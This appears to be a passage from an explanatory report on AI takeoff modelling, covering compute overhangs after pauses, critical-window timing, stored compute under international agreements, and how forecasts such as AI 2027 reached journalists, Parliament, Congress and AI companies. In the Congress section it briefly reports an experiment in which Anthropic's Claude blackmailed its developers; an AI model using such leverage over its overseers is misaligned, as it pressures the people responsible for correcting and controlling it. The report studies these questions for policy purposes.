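T is the date of a milestone without the pause, and T′ is its date with the pause. The pause starts at z and lasts δ. The rate at which growing compute speeds up research is g, which in this example is 0.7 × ln 2.5, or about 0.64 a year.

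With a two-year pause starting now, a milestone that was one year away arrives 16 months late. A milestone two years away arrives 10 months late, and one four years away arrives three months late. Progress therefore takes years to return to near the old trend.

The formula leaves out lost experience and training time, both of which would slow the catch-up. It also omits any sudden gain from larger training runs. If a ban covered only training, researchers could keep improving algorithms. With efficiency tripling each year, the first big run after a two-year ban could use 9 × 6.25, or about 56 times, as much effective compute as the last one before it.

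### Gaining time where it matters

Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that the total delay matters less than the time spent in a "critical window", the range of capabilities shortly before AI becomes dangerous, where preparation does the most good. In the case of misalignment, researchers could use this time to study systems close to the ones they worry about and use them for safety work. A short pause before the window only postpones it, and catch-up progress after the pause may shorten the window.

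The formula can show how large this effect is. Suppose that, at full speed, AI enters the window in one year and leaves it in two. The last column below shows how fast research goes at the end of the window, relative to how fast it would go with the same AI and today's compute.

| Policy | AI enters the window | Time in the window | AI leaves the window | Research speed on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
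| No restriction | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 3.6 |
| Two-year pause starting now | 28 months | 6 months | 34 months | 6.2 |
| Two-year pause starting in the middle of the window | 12 months | 32 months | 44 months | 10.4 |
| Research compute frozen at today's level | 17 months | 32 months | 49 months | 1 |

An immediate pause delays the end of the window by 10 months but halves the time spent inside it. A pause in the middle of the window gains much more useful time, but progress afterwards is almost three times as fast as at the same capability level without a pause. A policy can therefore delay dangerous AI but shorten takeoff, or lengthen takeoff but raise its peak speed.

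Freezing research compute gains as much time in the window as the well-timed pause, and nobody has to know in advance where the window is. But the freeze still leaves an overhang. After 49 months, companies own about 41 times as much compute as at the start. If the freeze suddenly ended and research regained its old share of the chips, progress would become about 14 times as fast.

Calero therefore proposes limits that can rise gradually. A hard cap would apply to all the compute a company uses for research and development, with a progressive tax on use just below the cap. He would cap the total because most algorithmic progress comes from work outside the final training runs. A separate cap on individual training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one model. Companies could earn a larger allowance by showing regulators that they can manage faster progress safely.

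He accepts that an overhang would still grow under these limits and make them harder to enforce. As chips and algorithms improve, more companies and countries can afford to break the limit, and they gain more by doing so. A restriction lasting several years might partly offset this by reducing demand for chips and so slowing hardware improvements. Another problem is that company-level caps mainly affect the leaders, which lets others catch up.

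Calero would still choose a complete pause in some cases, such as when danger could appear without warning or when preparation would take longer than slow progress would allow.

### When a software pause backfires

A simple model written for a debate about pausing AI suggests that pausing software research, or investing more in training early on, can increase the peak speed of takeoff. The model adds up progress in spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, all measured in orders of magnitude, and assumes that rapid takeoff starts at a fixed total. Each source has a limited amount of progress left. If software contributes less before takeoff, AI researchers have more software improvements left to make once takeoff begins, and they can improve software faster than they can build chips.

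Suppose software can improve by ten orders of magnitude in all, and three of them come before takeoff, leaving seven. If a software pause means that only one comes before takeoff, nine remain. In the model, software progress during takeoff is proportional to what remains, so it starts about 29% faster with the pause.

The chips that train an AI can later run copies of it, so higher spending also allows more copies. With 100 times as much training compute, the chips can run ten times as many. When spending grows three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed in the takeoff model rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the extra copies, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. These figures are illustrative, because many of the takeoff model's inputs are arbitrary.

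The standard growth equation supports the conclusion about software, because a positive β means that improvements are easier to find when software is less advanced. Suppose AI reaches the start of takeoff with ten times as many chips and software a tenth as efficient. The same number of AI researchers can run, but software growth starts 10^β times as fast, which is about twice as fast if β is 0.3 and ten times as fast if β is 1.

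The conclusion about investment is weaker. In the model, the potential for extra spending is fixed, but one reader pointed out that it grows as the world makes more AI chips, so using it early leaves it less time to grow. The effect also disappears if companies would have reached maximum spending before takeoff anyway.

A software pause gains time first, even if it later raises the peak speed of takeoff. At 2.5-fold growth a year, chips take about two and a half years to make up for a tenfold improvement in software. Whether that delay is worth a faster peak depends on how people use it.

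### Is a faster restart more dangerous?

Faster progress after a pause doesn't always mean more risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of keeping a given AI in use, which grows with time, from the danger of each step to a stronger AI. Its main scenario uses the AI Futures Project's illustrative 18-month takeoff with a 75% risk of catastrophe.

If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff still lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points. The AI in use during the pause is relatively weak, and growing compute later helps the company move through the more dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk because a much more dangerous AI stays in use throughout the pause.

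This result assumes that a step is equally dangerous however quickly a company takes it. People who worry about an overhang usually believe that faster steps are more dangerous, because a rushed company has less time to notice and fix problems. If they are right, the faster restart could cancel the benefit of the pause.

Productive safety research matters far more than this effect. If the company moves its research compute to safety during the 12 months, the risk falls from 75% to 15%. Afterwards it follows its original path a year late instead of catching up. Compute quadruples each year in this scenario, so following that path takes an eighth of the company's compute instead of half. The company can use the spare chips to serve customers, so restarting at the old pace doesn't leave them idle.

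The same calculation casts some doubt on waiting for a critical window. Pausing at the start of takeoff remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting about nine months becomes clearly better only if early safety knowledge also loses half its value as AI advances, and even then it lowers the remaining risk only from 30% to 27%. All these figures depend on how much safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

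Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also lists overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm. He warns against imagining one long pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He prefers safety standards that apply at every new level of capability, with a workable way for developers to meet them and continue. If those standards hold, companies can't use all their stored chips for a sudden jump.

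### Stored compute under an international agreement

An overhang can grow much larger under an international agreement, because the agreement could last many years. AI Futures Project acknowledges that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff if such an agreement collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates how fast that takeoff could be under the project's proposal, Plan A. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast (equivalent to an exponent of 0.7). An explosion that would otherwise last a year could therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040.

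The one-day figure is hard to believe, because the calculation uses the same exponent across a 10,000-fold increase in compute and leaves out training time. But even an explosion lasting two months would leave governments little time to respond. Plan A would also create a software overhang, since researchers would publish algorithms that companies weren't allowed to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt those algorithms immediately.

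Stored compute also makes an agreement harder to keep. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country that is six months behind the leader and secretly resumes development while the leader stays paused. If it resumes at the start of the agreement, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes a year later, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7, although the gap in capability hasn't changed. Each side therefore has to detect cheating faster as the agreement goes on, which requires more monitoring.

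In Gan's main example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. That period falls to 11 months if compute doubles every three months instead of every six, and rises to 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on invented values for what each country gains, but the time available to respond shrinks whenever compute keeps growing while capabilities stay frozen.

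Plan A would let each side destroy the other's data centres if the agreement breaks down. Forethought doubts that a government would detect cheating and act within days. The government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheater from rebuilding, and by then these could make up most of the physical economy.

The alternative is to freeze the stock of chips and let software improve slowly, which leaves much less stored compute. If this proved unsafe, governments could later allow more chips, whereas getting rid of existing chips and factories would be much harder. But secret projects can copy software more easily than hardware. Relying on better software might also require models whose reasoning people can't read, while extra chips would allow larger models that reason in plain language. Forethought leans towards starting with slow software progress but isn't sure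 which approach is safer.

Freezing the chip stock wouldn't stop algorithms from improving in secret. Carlsmith calculates that if algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling about every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. He thinks a large group of countries could prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, and that those first years would be the most valuable for safety research.

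## How the models have shaped public and official views

Takeoff models have reached far more people than the specialists who build them, mainly through the scenario *AI 2027*. Their influence on opinion is hard to measure because AI improved quickly over the same period, which could have made people worry about acceleration even if they had never seen a model. A politician who names a forecast has at least come across it. When a company reaches the same conclusion as the models from its own records, the models may have contributed nothing. A hearing held after a forecast came out is even weaker evidence of influence.

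### The readers of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Twelve days later, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explained it to lawyers and policy specialists on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, 2025). Kokotajlo also appeared on the New York Times podcast Interesting Times, whose host, Ross Douthat, told listeners that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us". Douthat said the scenario had given him about two hours of dark thoughts before he went back to covering tariffs and the new pope.

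Douthat's introduction mentioned a single year, but the project's own takeoff forecast for superintelligence ranged from June 2027 to after 2100. Astral Codex Ten had announced the scenario under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

US Vice President JD Vance was the most senior person to say he had read the paper. He mentioned it in Douthat's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (May 2025). Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

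One critic of *AI 2027* took Vance's interview answer about a pause as proof that the story had failed, because its arms race with China had drawn attention away from its warning about safety. Another reader thought it remarkable that a vice president had not rejected a pause outright. The interview is weak evidence for either view, because American officials had treated new technology as a contest with China for years before the scenario appeared, and Vance discussed how China was likely to respond, not how fast takeoff might be.

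In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario got more attention than he expected, around the 90th percentile of his expectations. Much of it was positive, including from people who disagreed with the forecast but thought it worth reading. But the title led many readers to focus on when AGI would arrive, and some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median. He was also disappointed that so few people had built on the work, for example by writing good alternative scenarios.

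### The changed dates

In late 2025 and January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories.

In January the AI Futures Project replied with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It accepted that the forecasts had moved later but listed three kinds of mistake in the coverage. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some credited Kokotajlo with dates that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's parameters, although the site labelled them as Lifland's. Several compared the year the authors had once considered most likely with a new median.

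That last comparison exaggerates the change. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year, so switching from one to the other adds a delay even if the forecast hasn't moved. Kokotajlo's forecasts for AGI show the size of the effect:

| What is compared | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year with most likely year | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
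| Median with median | 2028 | End of 2030 | 2 to 3 years |
| Old most likely year with new median | 2027 | End of 2030 | 3 to 4 years |

Either way, the change was small compared with his earlier revisions. His median was around 2070 in 2018 (a rough inference from a probability he gave for 2040), 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November. It stayed at 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025.

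According to Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, news of the delay angered Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, who felt misled. If so, a revision that forecasters would regard as routine made at least one official trust them less. The project has since moved its dates earlier, so a reader who had seen only the January headlines would wrongly think the latest change was a delay.

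These articles were almost entirely about timelines. The AI Futures Project considers takeoff at least as important to forecast, but says it gets far less attention. A government that reads only about a later date for AGI does not learn how long it would then have to respond.

### What a median leaves out

A forecaster's median takeoff time can differ from the gap between their median dates for the milestones. In early 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was 2032 and his median for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything was 2035, but he told AXRP that his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

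Readers who subtract a forecaster's published median dates can conclude that he expects a much slower takeoff than he does. Suppose the Automated Coder is equally likely to arrive in 2, 5 or 12 years, and the next milestone is equally likely to take another six months, one year or six years. The median of the nine equally likely combinations puts the later milestone eight years away. The median dates are therefore three years apart, but the median takeoff lasts one year.

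The median duration also hides a wide range. Lifland's median from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, but he put about a 20% chance on ten years or more. His dates for the Automated Coder were just as uncertain, with a 20th percentile around the end of 2027 and a 75th in the late 2030s or perhaps 2040. A minister who heard only "2032" would not learn that Lifland gave substantial probability to dates within the current parliament and within the one after next.

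Companies have caused some of this confusion themselves. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is partly about what probability Anthropic had in mind. Some of Anthropic's statements, such as those beginning "we expect", suggest more than 50%, but the company's wording varied. Without a stated probability, nobody can tell how much a missed date should count against the forecaster.

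### Parliament and Congress

On 22 January 2026, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of the House of Lords mentioned the risks highlighted by "analyses such as AI 2027", a takeoff scenario, and asked how the British government was preparing. The minister described the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, and its international partnerships, but did not discuss the scenario or say how quickly the government expected AI to advance.

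The Lords returned to the subject three times in the next two weeks. On 26 January, Baroness Lloyd said there was a lot of debate about the path and pace of AI development (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). She cited the institute's finding that capabilities had risen sharply over 18 months and were almost certain to keep growing. This describes the recent trend and would be true whether or not AI research was about to accelerate. Three days later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). On 3 February, Lord Leong, again speaking for the government, told the House that "some experts" believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). He gave no probability and did not estimate what would happen afterwards.

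Fortune (2026) reported that by July more than 125 British lawmakers were backing a ControlAI campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. ControlAI's role suggests that organised campaigning did at least as much as any forecast to bring the subject to Parliament. Campaigners may well have read the forecasts, but a lawmaker can support a moratorium because superintelligence seems dangerous whatever the speed of takeoff.

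In June 2025, less than three months after *AI 2027* came out, the US House Select Committee on the CCP heard evidence on AI competition with China (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about strategic surprise from automated AI research, a question Mowshowitz praised in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Others asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI, and Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on a bill that would require AGI to follow human values and the law.

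Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter article about the hearing, describes it as a leap in lawmakers' understanding but mentions no takeoff model. Moran's question is about the feedback loop that the models describe, so someone familiar with them may have influenced it, but we can't tell from the date alone. Committee members also discussed an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had blackmailed its developers, and politicians may find a vivid experiment more persuasive than an equation.

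### Companies and their employees

In May 2026, a mainstream political column, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), used "intelligence explosion" in its headline and reported Anthropic's promise to publish more about how AI was speeding up its own work. In June the company published *When AI builds itself*. Jack Clark, who co-wrote it, said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that the company wanted lawmakers to know about recursive self-improvement before they heard about it from others.

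Anthropic shares a conclusion with the takeoff models but doesn't rely on them. Its evidence is METR's time horizons, public benchmarks and internal records, and the only modelling formula it mentions is Amdahl's law. Its essay describes three possible futures. Progress might stall, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely. AI might do most of the development work while people set directions and judge results, which is where Anthropic thinks the trend is heading. Or AI might build its own successors, and the supply of computing power and the discovery of better algorithms would then set the pace. The essay doesn't give probabilities or durations for these futures, so it can't be used to estimate how long a government would have to respond.

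Anthropic said that the world should have the option of a pause. It expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other developers near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it, and it warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let less cautious developers catch up. Fortune reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause", which conveyed the most dramatic part of this position without the conditions. Coverage of *AI 2027* similarly gave the year but left out the range.

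Some readers suspected a commercial motive. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who found "some marketing" in the essay along with many sincere beliefs. The analyst Michael Spencer observed that start-ups focused on self-improving AI were attracting large early investments. In Germany, Schlak (2026) noted in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* that companies were raising hundreds of millions on the idea. ("Foom" is a nickname for a very sudden intelligence explosion.) Companies that profit from the belief in rapid self-improvement have a reason to promote it, though Anthropic's warnings could also bring the company stricter regulation.

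In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by the AI Futures Project. They requested the ability to slow down, so someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely could sign the letter as a precaution.

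In this case, the letter influenced the modelling, with no documented influence in the other direction. The AI Futures Project spent most of the following week drafting proposals for how pacing could work, and used its takeoff model to estimate the effects of some of them. The model helped turn the letter's general request into numerical rules, such as a minimum share of computing power for customers.

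Company safety policies use measures closer to the quantities in takeoff models. Anthropic's threshold, a doubled pace of progress, measures acceleration, but crossing it wouldn't show whether the feedback loop could sustain itself. Even with r well above 1, the pace might not double until AI was doing most of the work, leaving little time between the warning and the explosion. Such a threshold is a useful warning, but a company also needs to estimate the strength of the feedback loop to know how urgently to respond.

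### The advice of Chan and colleagues

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, from September 2026, is the most direct link between takeoff models and policy advice. Its 22 authors include Andrew Barto, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Clark.

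Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r to address the problem of diminishing returns. They cite Whitfill and Wu on shortages of computing power; Davidson, Halperin and colleagues on tasks that are hard to automate; and Cunningham and colleagues on how close today's productivity gains are to the threshold for an explosion. They conclude that an explosion is consistent with the evidence, which they call preliminary and sometimes mixed.

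The paper's well-known authors add less independent support for the models than they might seem to. Davidson, Eth and the economist Anton Korinek are also authors, and all three helped produce models or estimates that the paper cites. Several others work for companies that are trying to automate AI research. The paper shows that prominent scientists and company leaders take the models seriously enough to base public advice on them, but it includes no new test of them.

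It treats uncertainty more carefully than the press did, though the most dramatic figures are still the easiest to find. The main text gives the central estimates of r and the tenfold acceleration that could result, but the 90% intervals, two of which extend below 1, are in an endnote. A policymaker who reads only the main text will learn that the uncertainty is substantial, but not that it includes values of r at which progress would slow down.

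The advice has three priorities:

| Priority | Examples of what governments should consider |
|---|---|
| See how far automation has gone | Standard reports from companies; outside evaluation of AI before companies use it internally; auditors or supervisors based inside companies |
| Steer and constrain an explosion | Limits on how much capabilities can increase in a given period; ways to pause particular research work in data centres; isolated networks for automated research; tools to verify international agreements |
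| Prepare to adapt | Emergency plans for extreme progress; safe use of AI in government; limits on governments' own use of AI; better defences against biological threats |

Most of these don't depend on a particular value of r. The argument for acting early is that new institutions can take years to build, while an intelligence explosion might be over in months, so governments should prepare now and activate stronger measures as evidence appears. Someone who thinks r is probably below 1 could still accept the reporting rules, which would help estimate r. Limits on capabilities are harder to justify on that view, since they could delay medical and economic benefits to prevent an explosion that would not have happened. The paper also warns that badly designed powers could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one.

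Existing law requires companies to disclose little of the information that matters most in takeoff models. Chan and colleagues examined reporting frameworks that include California's and New York's 2025 laws on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. They found that the frameworks either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally for research or don't specify which indicators to report.

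They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Britain's technology department published, for its account of risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, not for an estimate of takeoff speed. Bengio is its first author, and Davidson, Hadshar and Ho are among its many contributors. Modellers have therefore helped write an official report, though the list of contributors alone doesn't show how much it drew on their models.

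Think tanks have taken up the subject too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* studies how governments could oversee AI that improves itself. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), Dean W. Ball predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI takes over research. He expects almost all of this to happen out of public view, with no single event that outsiders could recognise. His prediction is another argument for the reporting that Chan and colleagues want.

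### What sceptics dispute

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, calls *AI 2027* a work of fiction and regrets that people took it so seriously. The hosts of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 were equally dismissive and pointed out that all five of its authors had links to the online community LessWrong. A small group with shared assumptions can make the same mistake in several models at once, and many takeoff estimates share authors and data.

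The charge of fiction applies more to the story than to the forecasts behind it, some of which have proved testable. But readers could not always tell the two apart. Responding to titotal's critique, the AI Futures Project admitted that a graph it had shared on social media did not closely match its model's typical path to superhuman coders in March 2027. Lifland told AXRP that he accepted some of the technical criticism and changed the model, but rejected the argument that such forecasting has little value.

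Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. Narayanan debated this with Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast. However, slow adoption doesn't by itself prevent a fast takeoff inside an AI company. Anthropic itself expects most people to feel change only as fast as the slowest steps allow, because more intelligence can't speed up observing a drug's effects over decades of use or bring forward an election.

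Modellers disagree about AGI timelines. In a podcast on the subject, two researchers at Epoch AI explained why their estimates of the time to major milestones differed by a factor of two or three. They discussed whether the transformation would come mainly from AI doing superhuman research or from AI doing ordinary work throughout the economy. Economic statistics should give governments some warning if ordinary work matters more, but if research matters more, the first signs would appear in the internal records of a few companies.

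The British government has avoided choosing between these views. On 26 January it told the Lords that the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it are both still debated (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). That is accurate, but a government could give the same answer whether it expected takeoff to last decades or months, and those timelines would call for very different preparations.
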